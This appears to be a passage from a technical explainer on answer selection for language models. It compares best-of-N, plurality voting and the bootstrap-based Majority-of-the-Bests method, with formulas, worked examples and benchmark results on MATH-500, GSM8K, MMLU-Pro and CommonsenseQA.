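Most measurements are of the mode of π_1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the share of questions on which the base model's most common answer is correct the *modal ceiling*, because the accuracy of plurality voting approaches this share as the number of samples grows. They measured it using 256 answers per MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model that solves about 27% of the problems with one sample. Coverage reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples.

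The correct answer had a majority of the samples on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, it was the most common answer with less than half of the samples, because the errors were scattered across different wrong answers. This second group makes up more than half of the problems that voting got right. Condorcet's original theorem would cover only the first group.

Stronger models have a higher accuracy ceiling on the same benchmark. Li and Long drew nine answers per problem and found that the most frequent answer was wrong on 28.4% of MATH-500 problems for gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With both models, the correct answer was among the nine but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems. A reward model could have selected the correct answer on these. On most of the other failures, none of the nine answers was correct, so only further sampling could have helped.

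Komiyama and colleagues compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over unlimited samples for 11 reasoning models, estimating both from at least 80 answers per problem. The following models have results on both AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA.

| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, unlimited vote | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, unlimited vote |
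|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 60.0% | 73.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 65.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% | 80.0% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |

The vote was more accurate in all 35 such comparisons reported across four benchmarks, by between 0.3 and 23 points. Voting certainly lowered accuracy on some individual questions, but the gains on others outweighed those losses in every comparison. All six models in the table gained more on AIME than on GPQA, possibly because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so errors can scatter widely, while GPQA questions have only three wrong options. However, the two benchmarks also test different things, and a single AIME 2025 problem changes the score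 by 3.3 points.

Scores can raise a method's accuracy above the modal ceiling, because the mode of π_N can be correct when the mode of π_1 is not. However, in the AIME 2025 experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, best-of-32 was less accurate than an ordinary vote. Bay and Yearick's suggestion that best-of-N with a real reward model falls between the modal ceiling and coverage is therefore too optimistic as a general rule.

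### How often best-of-N leaves room for improvement

On question 647 in the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a single sample is correct 30% of the time, and best-of-N never reached an 80% success rate. Rakhsha and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and wrong samples for this question and found that the two distributions overlapped, so some wrong solutions could still get the top score in large batches. At any N where best-of-N has a success probability above 50% on this question, the correct answer must be the one it selects most often. Choosing the most frequently selected answer would then raise the probability of being correct from less than 80% to 100%.

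Almost all of the possible gain or loss from choosing the most frequently selected answer comes from questions on which best-of-N succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, like the roughly 175 out of 500 mentioned earlier. Above 90%, this choice can raise the success rate by less than 10 points. Below 10%, it can usually only lower the rate, by less than 10 points, because a correct answer with so little probability can't be the most frequent one on a question with at most ten options.

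Rakhsha and colleagues tested choosing the mode by estimating π_N from large pools of samples and returning its most probable answer. This raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points over best-of-N, depending on N, which is a net gain of 25 to 50 correct answers on 500 questions. If best-of-N succeeds half the time on average on the 175 uncertain questions, it gets about 88 of them right. The gain then implies that the correct answer was the mode on very roughly 65% to 80% of them. On the rest, a wrong answer was the most probable, so choosing the mode removed any chance best-of-N had of being correct.

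## How can the most frequently selected answer be found from one batch of samples?

Running best-of-N on a single batch of N scored samples gives one answer but doesn't show how often other batches would have given the same one. A simple remedy is to split the batch into k groups of m samples, run best-of-m on each group, and take a plurality vote among the k winners. Rakhsha and colleagues call this BoN+SC, short for best-of-N plus self-consistency. Each winner is an independent draw from π_m, the selection distribution of best-of-m, so a vote among enough groups returns the mode of π_m.

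However, a batch yields few groups, so with N = 64 and m = 8 there are only eight votes. Larger groups would mean even fewer votes, and smaller groups would make less use of the scores. Each sample also competes with only seven others, although 64 samples can form more than four billion different groups of eight.

The result can also depend on an arbitrary split. Suppose eight samples have the following final answers, ranked by score from 8 (highest) to 1 (lowest).

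| Rank | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | B | A | A | C | C | B | C | C |

With the same samples and scores, the vote can return different answers depending on how the samples are paired. Pairing 8 with 5, 7 with 4, 6 with 3 and 2 with 1 gives the winners B, A, A and C, so the vote returns A. Pairing neighbours (8 with 7, 6 with 5, and so on) gives B, A, C and C, so the vote returns C. Pairing 8 with 7, 6 with 5, 4 with 2 and 3 with 1 returns B.

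Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, discuss the same procedure as a general statistical tool called "sample splitting". They raise the same two objections to it and show that averaging over all groups of size m gives an estimate with smaller variance.

### The method step by step

Majority-of-the-Bests (MoB) reuses the samples instead of dividing them up:

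1. Draw m samples at random from the batch, with replacement, so that the same sample can turn up more than once.
2. Keep the final answer of the highest-scored sample among them.
3. Repeat this many times. Rakhsha and colleagues consider 10,000 repetitions sufficient.
4. Return the answer kept most often.

This procedure requires no new samples or scores. Drawing repeatedly from the same batch is called the *bootstrap*, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The batch stands in for the base model, so the share of repetitions in which an answer is selected estimates that answer's probability under π_m, where m is the *subsample size*.

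The repetitions are not actually necessary, because the shares have an exact formula. Number the samples from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, and assume that there are no ties. A single draw is one of the lowest k samples with probability k/N, and all m draws are among them with probability (k/N)^m. Sample k has the top score if all the draws are among the lowest k but not all among the lowest k − 1. The probability of this is

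(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m.

An answer's estimated probability is the sum of these probabilities over all the samples that share that final answer. Sorting the scores is the only step that takes much computation. Rakhsha and colleagues used this formula in all their experiments.

MoB is therefore a weighted vote in which a sample's weight depends only on its rank. For m = 3 in the example, the weights from top to bottom are 169, 127, 91, 61, 37, 19, 7 and 1, which sum to 512. Answer A gets 127 + 91 = 218, B gets 169 + 19 = 188, and C gets 61 + 37 + 7 + 1 = 106. The next table shows the shares for other values of m.

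| m | A | B | C | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | C |
| 2 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 31.3% | A |
| 3 | 42.6% | 36.7% | 20.7% | A |
| 4 | 43.4% | 43.0% | 13.7% | A |
| 5 | 41.8% | 49.4% | 8.9% | B |
| 8 | 32.0% | 65.7% | 2.3% | B |

When m = 1, all weights are equal and MoB is plurality voting, which returns C. As m grows, the weight of the top sample approaches 1 and MoB becomes best-of-N, which returns B. For intermediate values of m, it returns A, though nothing in the batch shows whether A is correct. A has only two samples, but they rank second and third. B has one very high score and one low one, and C is common but never scores near the top.

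The same calculation applies to the five solutions to the question about Jeff and Brad, whose answers, from highest to lowest reward, were 400, 80, 80, 100 and 25. With m = 2, the correct answer, 80, gets 12/25 of the weight and 400 gets 9/25, so MoB corrects the error of best-of-5. With m = 3, 400 gets 61/125 and 80 gets 56/125, so MoB selects 400, as best-of-5 does.

### How much reusing the samples gains

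With N = 64 and m = 8, the eight top-ranked samples together have 66% of the weight, and the bottom half of the batch has 0.4%. The vote thus has far fewer than 64 effective participants. A standard way to count them is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the number of equally weighted votes that would vary as much. For MoB this comes to about

N(2m − 1)/m²,

or a little under 2N/m. Splitting the batch into groups gives N/m votes, so reusing the samples nearly doubles the effective number. For N = 64 and m = 8, it raises the number from 8 to about 15. The count assumes that the mix of answers is about the same throughout the high scores from which the winners come. If the mix changes with the score, the gain can differ.

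In the previous section's example, a vote needed 50 runs of best-of-64, or 3,200 samples, to find the mode reliably. By this count, MoB needs about 1,600 samples to do as well with m = 64, which is still a lot for one question. Reducing the number further requires a smaller m. With m = 25, for example, about 640 samples would be enough.

Rakhsha and colleagues compared bootstrapping with separate runs on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, using Qwen2.5-3B as the base model and ArmoRM as the reward model. With m fixed at 8, bootstrapping estimated π_8 more accurately at every N they tried. With m set to the square root of N, it also selected the correct answer more often, especially when N was small.

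The experiments estimated the true selection distributions by bootstrapping from 1,400 samples per question, because these distributions could not be observed directly. Oracle MoB, the hypothetical method that knows π_N, was therefore implemented as MoB with 1,400 samples and m = N. The estimate is precise for m = 8, which gives more than 300 effective votes. For m = 64 there are only about 43, so when two answers had nearly equal selection probabilities, Oracle MoB must sometimes have picked the less probable one.

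### Why the usual bootstrap fails

Most users of the bootstrap draw as many items as the data contain, which here would mean m = N. That would seem natural, since the aim is to learn about best-of-N and not best-of-m. But the top-scored sample wins every resample in which it appears, and it appears with probability

1 − (1 − 1/N)^N,

which is never below 63.2%. With m = N, MoB therefore gives more than half the weight to the answer that best-of-N would return anyway. More samples don't help. If best-of-N selects the correct answer 43% of the time, the estimated probability is at least 63% whenever a correct sample has the top score, and at most 37% whenever a wrong one does, however large the batch.

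The bootstrap works well for statistics such as the mean, to which every item contributes a little. A large batch represents most of the score distribution well, but its very top is a single sample, and the winner of a resample of size N nearly always comes from the top few. With m = N, there are only about two effective votes, regardless of N.

The bootstrap is well known to fail for extremes. Bickel and colleagues tested it in simulations of lower bounds on the smallest possible value of a distribution. The bounds were supposed to hold 90% of the time, but those from the ordinary bootstrap held 75% of the time with both 50 and 400 observations. With resamples of only 16 items, the bounds held 82% of the time for 50 observations and 87% for 100. With resamples of 80 items from 400 observations, they held 86% of the time.

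### When the estimate is reliable

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes accurate as the batch grows if m grows too, but more slowly than N. They measure the error by taking the difference between the estimated and true probability of each answer under π_m, and adding up the sizes of these differences. The theorem has three assumptions:

- there are finitely many possible final answers;
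- every answer meets one of the three conditions of the tail-ratio theorem, so that its probability of being selected settles down as N grows;
- m tends to infinity and m/N tends to zero.

The probability that the error exceeds any fixed amount, however small, then tends to zero.

The reason is easiest to see if the m samples are drawn without replacement. Every set of m different samples is a genuine batch of m independent draws from the base model. The share of such sets that an answer z wins is therefore right on average: its expected value is exactly π_m(z). The variance of this share is no larger than that of a vote among N/m separate runs, which is

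π_m(z) · (1 − π_m(z)) · m/N.

The typical error is thus at most about √(m/N), which goes to zero as m/N does. This is essentially a theorem of Bickel and colleagues, and it requires no assumption about the upper tail of the scores.

MoB draws with replacement, so some draws are repeats. Repeats can't change which sample scores highest, so m draws that include d different samples have the same effect as a set of size d. When m is small compared with N, almost all the draws are different, and d is only slightly smaller than m. This gap has no effect in the limit as long as π_m converges, which the tail assumption guarantees. Formally, Rakhsha and colleagues verify a condition from Bickel and colleagues' theorem on sampling with replacement, namely that the result hardly changes if around √m of the m draws are repeats.

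The user wants to know about π_N, so without convergence there would also be little reason to look at π_m. As Bickel and colleagues point out, using smaller resamples changes the quantity being estimated, which makes sense only if the distributions for m and n approach the same limit. The resample size m has to grow because, for a fixed m, the estimate would converge to π_m, whose mode may differ from that of π_N.

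If one answer is the most probable in the limit, the theorem implies that MoB returns it with probability tending to 1. If two answers tie for most probable, the theorem does not determine which one MoB returns. It also does not guarantee that the returned answer is correct.

### Choosing the subsample size

A larger m brings π_m closer to π_N but leaves fewer effective votes. The theorem holds when m is any power of N with an exponent between 0 and 1, and the simplest choice is m = √N, rounded down. This gives m = 8 and about 15 effective votes for N = 64, and m = 32 and about 63 effective votes for N = 1,024.

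Alternatively, m can be chosen using the batch itself. If the estimates are reliable around some value of m, they should change little when m changes moderately. The adaptive rule that Rakhsha and colleagues use starts with N and repeatedly multiplies by q = 0.75, rounding down. It estimates the selection distribution for each candidate, finds the two neighbouring candidates whose distributions differ least, and takes one of them as m. They describe taking the larger of the two, but their formula takes the smaller. Rounding down eventually produces 1 twice, and the difference between two identical distributions is zero, so the rule would always choose m = 1 unless the implementation removed duplicates.

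For the batch of eight samples, the candidates are 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of A, B and C.

| Values of m compared | 8 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total difference | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The smallest difference is between 4 and 3, and MoB returns A with either.

The rule comes from *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap* (Bickel and Sakov, 2008), which gives general conditions under which it is valid and examines how well it works for confidence bounds on high percentiles. The rule builds on a result by Götze and Račkauskas. Rakhsha and colleagues interpret that result roughly to mean that, when there are only two possible outcomes and some technical conditions hold, the difference between the estimates for m and m/2 is proportional to the unobservable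 error one wants to minimise. The result doesn't cover questions with many possible answers.

In *moonboot*, a software package for bootstraps with small resamples, Dalitz and Lögler (2025) tested several such rules on four statistics, including the sample maximum. They recommend Bickel and Sakov's rule. Their confidence intervals came closer to the intended reliability as the sample grew, but the chosen m varied considerably from one sample to the next. Some of this variation may have come from estimating each distribution with 1,000 random resamples. MoB's exact formula eliminates that noise, though m still depends on which samples are in the batch.

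In Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments, m = √N and the adaptive rule both performed nearly as well as the best of several fixed powers of N. Changing q from 0.4 to 0.9 had little effect, moving accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points on any of five benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. The simpler rule, m = √N, therefore seems a reasonable default. The software library scorio, which includes MoB, uses it.

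### What a smaller m costs

MoB generates N samples but returns an estimate of the answer that best-of-m selects most often. Using m instead of N does no harm if the same answer is the mode at both sizes. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores of equal spread, best-of-100 selects the correct answer 84% of the time and best-of-10 only 65%. The correct answer is the mode in both cases, so a reliable estimate with m = 10 returns it.

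MoB is much less accurate than best-of-N when correct samples are rare and the reward model ranks them highly. Suppose that the reward model is perfect, that 2% of samples are correct, and that half of the wrong samples share one answer. With N = 128, best-of-N succeeds 92% of the time, since it needs only one correct sample. If the batch contains just one correct sample, MoB with m = 11 gives the correct answer only 8% of the weight and the common wrong answer around 46%. On average, the correct answer needs about five samples in the batch to get the most weight, so MoB succeeds only about one time in eight.

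Rakhsha and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiment with Gemma2-9B and ArmoRM. Replacing best-of-128 with best-of-m caused the greatest loss on questions where the reward model was accurate and the base model was weak. On such questions, MoB does better than best-of-N only if choosing the mode more than makes up for that loss.

### When a smaller m helps

Choosing m below N can also help, because the highest scores may be misleading. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three base models on 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K, using 512 stored responses to each. As N grew, the average score of the selected response kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

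A smaller m can help in the version of the Jeff and Brad question where the reward model always ranks 400 first and 80 second. The base model answers 400 a tenth of the time and 80 half the time. Best-of-25 is correct only if none of the 25 samples is 400, which happens 7% of the time. At most three of the 25 samples are 400 in 76% of batches, and MoB with m = 5 usually returns 80 for those batches.

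In best-of-N, drawing more samples always makes selection depend more heavily on the score, whereas MoB lets one choose the number of samples and the strength of selection separately. With m held at 5, a larger batch makes the estimate of π_5 more precise, and the probability of returning the correct answer rises towards 1. With m = √N, this probability no longer rises towards 1 once N reaches 49, because m is then 7 and best-of-7 returns 400 more often than 80.

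Neither rule for choosing m is designed to find the point where accuracy starts to fall. The square-root rule doesn't use the scores or answers, and the adaptive rule is based on whether the estimates are stable, which they can be around a wrong answer. Schweisthal and colleagues note that the best number of samples can't be determined from the scores alone. Finding it requires information about which answers are correct.

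### Only the order of the scores matters

MoB's weights depend only on how the scores rank, and best-of-N also uses only the ranking. MoB therefore doesn't require calibrating the scores or converting them into probabilities, and an extremely high score gets no more weight than any other top score would.

MoB ignores how far apart the scores are. A sample far ahead of the rest gets the same weight as one that is barely ahead. If large leads indicate correctness, MoB discards useful information.

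Ties need a rule, and Hariri and colleagues ask that one be specified for every selection method. scorio ranks tied samples by their position in the batch, which makes the result reproducible but favors the samples that come first. Suppose ten of 64 samples share the top score and m is 8. The first of them gets 11.8% of the weight and the tenth gets 4.1%. It would be fairer to give all ten the same weight. Together they win whenever at least one of them is drawn, so the group gets 1 − (54/64)^8, or 74%, and each sample gets 7.4%. With coarse scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, the choice between these rules could easily change the answer returned.

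Before ranking, scorio removes samples without a usable final answer, so N in the formula becomes the number of valid samples and the default m shrinks accordingly.

### The same weights as a measuring tool

Drawing without replacement leads to a very similar formula. The weight of the sample ranked k from the bottom is then

C(k − 1, m − 1) / C(N, m).

*V-STaR* uses these same weights to estimate the accuracy of best-of-m from a larger pool, as described earlier. It adds up the weights of the correct samples, which requires knowing which ones are correct. MoB instead adds up the weights for each final answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so it can be used when the correct answer is unknown.

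MoB could also use these weights. In the example with eight samples and m = 4, they give B 35, A 30 and C 5 out of 70, so MoB would return B instead of A. MoB's four draws with replacement contain only 3.3 different samples on average, so it favors high scores less than it would with four different samples. The difference is slight for larger batches with m = √N, since eight draws from 64 samples contain 7.6 different ones on average. Dalitz and Lögler prefer to draw without replacement because it works under weaker conditions.

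Drawing without replacement has the advantage that the accuracy estimate is right on average for any pool size. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to find how highly the selected response ranks. Without ties, the response selected by best-of-m has an average rank of exactly m/(m + 1) on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the pool size. For best-of-8, the average rank is about 0.89.

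An estimate that is right on average can still be very imprecise for a single question. *V-STaR* measures best-of-64 with 128 candidates per problem. The top candidate appears in half of all possible batches and is selected in each of them, so the estimate for that problem varies about as much as a vote among three independent runs. On a benchmark, these errors largely average out over hundreds of problems. MoB chooses an answer to one question, so its errors can't average out this way, and m must be a much smaller fraction of N.

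Schweisthal and colleagues extend the estimate to cases where only one response per prompt has a known outcome, such as feedback from a user. A separate model predicts the quality of the other responses in the pool, and the known outcomes correct its errors on average. Each known outcome is weighted by the probability that best-of-N selects that response divided by the probability that the base model writes it. The response's rank in the pool is enough to estimate this ratio, so the method also works with commercial models that don't provide the probabilities of their outputs.

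## How much accuracy does choosing the most frequently selected answer add?

MoB uses the same samples and scores as best-of-N, so any accuracy it adds takes almost no extra computation. In experiments by Rakhsha and colleagues, it added about 3.5 percentage points on average, with individual settings ranging from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 11.4.

The questions came from five benchmarks, with 500 from each: MATH-500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro mathematics, MMLU-Pro chemistry, and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Three base models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) wrote 512 solutions to every question, and two reward models scored them, which makes 30 settings. The reward models were ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, and GRM, with 3 billion. Each was the best of its size on the reasoning part of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.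 The main comparison uses N = 128, so the 512 solutions provide four separate batches per question, or 2,000 runs per setting.

Rakhsha and colleagues report that MoB improved on best-of-N in 25 of the 30 settings. More exactly, MoB with the adaptive choice of the subsample size m did better in 23, equally well in two and worse in five. The simpler rule m = √N, which gives m = 11 here, did better in 24 and worse in six, and its average gain was also 3.5 points. The MoB figures below are for the adaptive rule.

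The next table shows seven of the 30 settings. Accuracies are in percent, and the gains were calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | Base model | Reward model | Best-of-128 | Plurality vote | Weighted best-of-128 | MoB | Gain over best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama | ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 | +11.4 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | Llama | GRM | 53.1 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 60.8 | +7.7 |
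| MMLU-Pro mathematics | Qwen | ArmoRM | 66.0 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 69.8 | +3.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama | ArmoRM | 89.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 91.8 | +2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | Gemma | ArmoRM | 56.6 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 58.1 | +1.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen | ArmoRM | 80.2 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 79.4 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | Gemma | ArmoRM | 84.2 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 | −0.9 |

Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In the first row, weighted best-of-N did as well as MoB, and a plain vote without a reward model would have gained 9 of the 11 points. In the second row, MoB was more than 7 points ahead of every alternative. In the chemistry setting with Gemma, voting was 13 points worse than best-of-N, but MoB was still slightly better than best-of-N, so it was clearly using the scores and not just returning the most common answer. MoB was more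 accurate than a plurality vote in all 30 settings, by 4.5 points on average.

### Where MoB gained nothing

All five losses and both ties were on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The next table gives the average gain over best-of-128, in percentage points, for the three base models. It includes a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Rakhsha and colleagues tested in 15 additional settings.

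| Benchmark | ArmoRM | GRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +7.7 | +5.4 | +6.5 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | +3.4 | +3.8 | +5.2 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | +5.3 | +6.8 | +4.0 |
| GSM8K | +0.6 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| All five | +3.3 | +3.6 | +3.5 |

With Skywork, MoB was more accurate than best-of-N in 14 of the 15 settings. The exception was CommonsenseQA with Qwen, where MoB lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 77.0%, a larger loss than any with the older reward models. Replacing the reward model changed accuracy much less than replacing the selection rule did. Averaged over all benchmarks and base models, best-of-N was 66.8% accurate with ArmoRM, 66.6% with GRM and 67.2% with Skywork.

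MoB gained much more in settings where a plurality vote was already more accurate than best-of-N. In the ten such settings among the original 30, it gained 6.7 points on average, compared with 1.8 points in the other 20, which include all the losses and ties. The Skywork results follow the same pattern, with average gains of 6.5 and 2.5 points. This makes sense because the top scores must often be misleading if an unweighted vote does better than the top-scored sample, and MoB gives weight to several high-ranking samples instead of relying on one.

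On CommonsenseQA, best-of-N was more accurate than voting in every setting, usually by 1 to 4 points. MoB gained almost 3 points on GSM8K with Llama and ArmoRM, where best-of-N already had 89% accuracy, so high accuracy alone does not explain the lack of improvement on CommonsenseQA. Perhaps best-of-N returns the same answer every time to most CommonsenseQA questions, right or wrong, so choosing the mode would matter for few of them. CommonsenseQA also has only five options per question, so wrong answers can spread over fewer options than on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Measuring how often best-of-N answers each question correctly, as Rakhsha and colleagues did for MMLU-Pro mathematics, would show which explanation is right.

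### How certain the gains are

The differences between MoB and best-of-N have standard errors between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Nineteen of the 23 gains exceed two standard errors, while none of the five losses does. The loss with Skywork on CommonsenseQA is the only clear one, at almost four standard errors.

These standard errors treat the 2,000 runs in each setting as independent, but the runs use only 500 different questions. Four runs on one question tend to have similar results, so they provide less information about new questions than four runs on different questions would. In the worst case, when all four runs always agree, the true standard errors are twice as large, and sixteen of the gains would still exceed two of these larger standard errors. The 30 settings are not independent either, since they share questions, base models and reward models, so a count such as 25 out of 30 is weaker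 evidence than it looks. Still, the consistent gains on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro leave little doubt that MoB improves on best-of-N for these models.

### How close the estimate comes to the true mode

Oracle MoB, which uses a nearly exact estimate of the distribution, added 5 to 10 points to the accuracy of best-of-N. In one setting of that experiment, MMLU-Pro mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B and ArmoRM, MoB gained 3.9 points with 128 samples, somewhere between 40% and 80% of oracle MoB's gain.

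A better rule for choosing m would close little of this gap, since both rules already came close to the best fixed power of N. The gap comes mainly from having too few samples. With N = 128 and m = 11, MoB has only about 22 effective votes.

When the very highest scores are misleading, however, MoB with m = 11 can do better than Oracle MoB, even though Oracle MoB uses the exact distribution for N = 128.

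### Why the gains are largest for middling reward models

Rakhsha and colleagues compared voting, best-of-N and MoB on the true-or-false example with exponential noise, which shows how the gain depends on the quality of the reward model. With unlimited samples, best-of-N succeeds with probability cp / (1 − p + cp), while MoB always succeeds if p is above 1/(1 + c) and always fails if p is below it.

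Suppose a benchmark's questions are spread evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, and c is the same for all of them. Plurality voting then has an accuracy of 50%, whatever the reward model. Averaging over p gives the following accuracies for the other two methods.

| Tail ratio c | Best-of-N | MoB | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 61.4% | 66.7% | 5.3 |
| 6 | 77.0% | 85.7% | 8.7 |
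| 20 | 88.7% | 95.2% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 96.3% | 99.0% | 2.7 |

The gain is largest when c is about 6. With uninformative scores, choosing the mode helps on half of the questions and hurts equally on the other half. With a very good reward model, best-of-N is already right nearly every time, so there is little to gain. Changes on single questions can be much larger than the average. MoB raises the success probability from 50% to 100% on questions just above the threshold and lowers it from 50% to zero on questions just below.

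Real questions vary in both p and c, and real batches are limited in size. In the breakdown of MMLU-Pro mathematics questions by Gemma's success rate and ArmoRM's pairwise accuracy, MoB's largest improvements over best-of-128 came where both models were good enough for the correct answer to be the mode, but not good enough for best-of-N to find it nearly every time. The smaller subsample size reduced accuracy most where Gemma was weak and ArmoRM was accurate.

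The breakdown is a plausible account of when MoB helps and agrees with the theory, but it comes from a setting where gains and losses almost cancelled out and overall accuracy rose by only 1.1 points (standard error 0.7). Grouping the questions by pairwise accuracy is also imperfect, since selection from 128 samples depends mostly on the highest scores.

### A stricter comparison

Best-of-N is a weak alternative to MoB on some benchmarks, so the next table compares MoB with the other three methods. It gives MoB's average lead over each, in percentage points, across all five benchmarks and three base models.

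| Reward model | Over best-of-N | Over plurality vote | Over weighted best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| GRM | 3.6 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| Skywork | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

MoB's 9.7-point lead over weighted best-of-N with GRM comes mostly from CommonsenseQA, where the weighted method was right on 36% to 55% of questions, compared with 76% to 79% for a plain vote. The weighted method adds up raw scores, which works only if the scores are on a suitable scale. If they are negative, for example, each extra sample with the same answer lowers that answer's total. Rakhsha and colleagues do not discuss the cause, but the comparison with GRM mainly shows that MoB avoids this kind of failure, since it uses only the ranking of the scores.

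Where weighted best-of-N works properly, MoB's advantage is small. On MATH-500 with the two original reward models, ArmoRM and GRM, MoB was on average 6.6 points more accurate than best-of-N but only 1.4 points more accurate than weighted best-of-N. With Skywork, weighted best-of-N was more accurate than MoB in five of the 15 settings (all three MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro settings with Llama, and both MMLU-Pro settings with Gemma). The largest difference was on MMLU-Pro mathematics with Llama, where weighted best-of-N was 69.5% accurate and MoB 66.0%. With ArmoRM and GRM, MoB was less accurate than weighted best-of-N in only two of 30 settings, so those results alone would have suggested that MoB is nearly always at least as good.

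Even against the most accurate of the three alternatives in each setting, MoB was ahead in 20 of the original 30 settings, with an average lead of 1.3 points across all 30. With Skywork, it was ahead in nine of 15, by an average of 0.2 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to MoB because a user would not know in advance which alternative was best. It shows that MoB's main advantage is its reliability across reward models and benchmarks, and that anyone who can test several methods on questions with known answers has less to gain from it.

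### Evidence from other research groups

No independent measurement of MoB's accuracy appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026), a study of when to stop sampling. Singh and Chowdhury did not test MoB, but one of their settings, MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B and ArmoRM, is also among the 30 above. They compared best-of-N with a vote that gives higher-scored samples more weight.

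| N | Best-of-N | Score-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| 32 | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| 64 | 69.2% | 77.0% |
| 128 | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| 512 | 69.8% | 77.8% |

At N = 128, the weighted vote was 7.4 points more accurate than best-of-N. MoB's gain in the same setting was 7.9 points. These figures don't show which method is better, because best-of-128 scored 70.2% in one study and 60.6% in the other, presumably due to different prompts, sampling settings or grading. They do confirm that best-of-N can be improved by several points with these models, and that MoB is not the only way to do it.

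Most of this improvement does not require the reward model. Two stopping rules that Singh and Chowdhury tested count only votes, and both reached 76.8% with a limit of 128 samples. In the MoB experiments, a plurality vote likewise accounted for 5.8 of the 7.9 points. In the table, best-of-N was only about 1 point better at its peak than at N = 128, so using the best N would have removed little of the gain. This addresses a possible objection to the MoB results, that best-of-128 is a poor baseline because best-of-N had already passed its peak.

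The gain may be smaller with a better reward model. When Singh and Chowdhury replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork V2 model and used 24 samples, best-of-N rose to 76.8% and the score-weighted vote to 78.8%, a difference of only 2 points. MoB's results with Skywork do not show such a decline. With the same base model and benchmark but 128 samples, MoB still beat best-of-N by 6.4 points.

### Reasoning models and longer answers

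The three base models in the MoB experiments date from 2024, have at most 9 billion parameters and were not trained to reason at length before answering. Hariri and colleagues provide the most suitable material for testing MoB on newer models. Their software library, scorio, implements MoB, and their data include 80 solutions per question by reasoning models from 2025 and 2026. They describe MoB but report no accuracy for it, although they do report results for plurality voting and best-of-80 on 186 competition problems, using Qwen3.6, which scored each solution without access to the correct answer.

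| Base model | One sample | Vote among 80 | Best-of-80 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 32.9% | 45.7% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 62.8% | 80.1% | 75.8% | 91.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 73.0% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 93.5% |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how long the model reasons. In three of the four rows, the vote was more accurate than best-of-80, though by only five to eight problems. In the older experiments, MoB gained most over best-of-N when the vote was ahead. At low effort, best-of-80 was 12 points ahead, similar to the chemistry setting with Gemma, where MoB did only slightly better than best-of-N. In all four rows, the better of the two methods chose a wrong answer on at least 5% of the problems even though at least one of the 80 solutions was correct, so there is some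 room for improvement. Hariri and colleagues released the solutions with their recorded scores and outcomes, so others could measure MoB's accuracy without generating new solutions.

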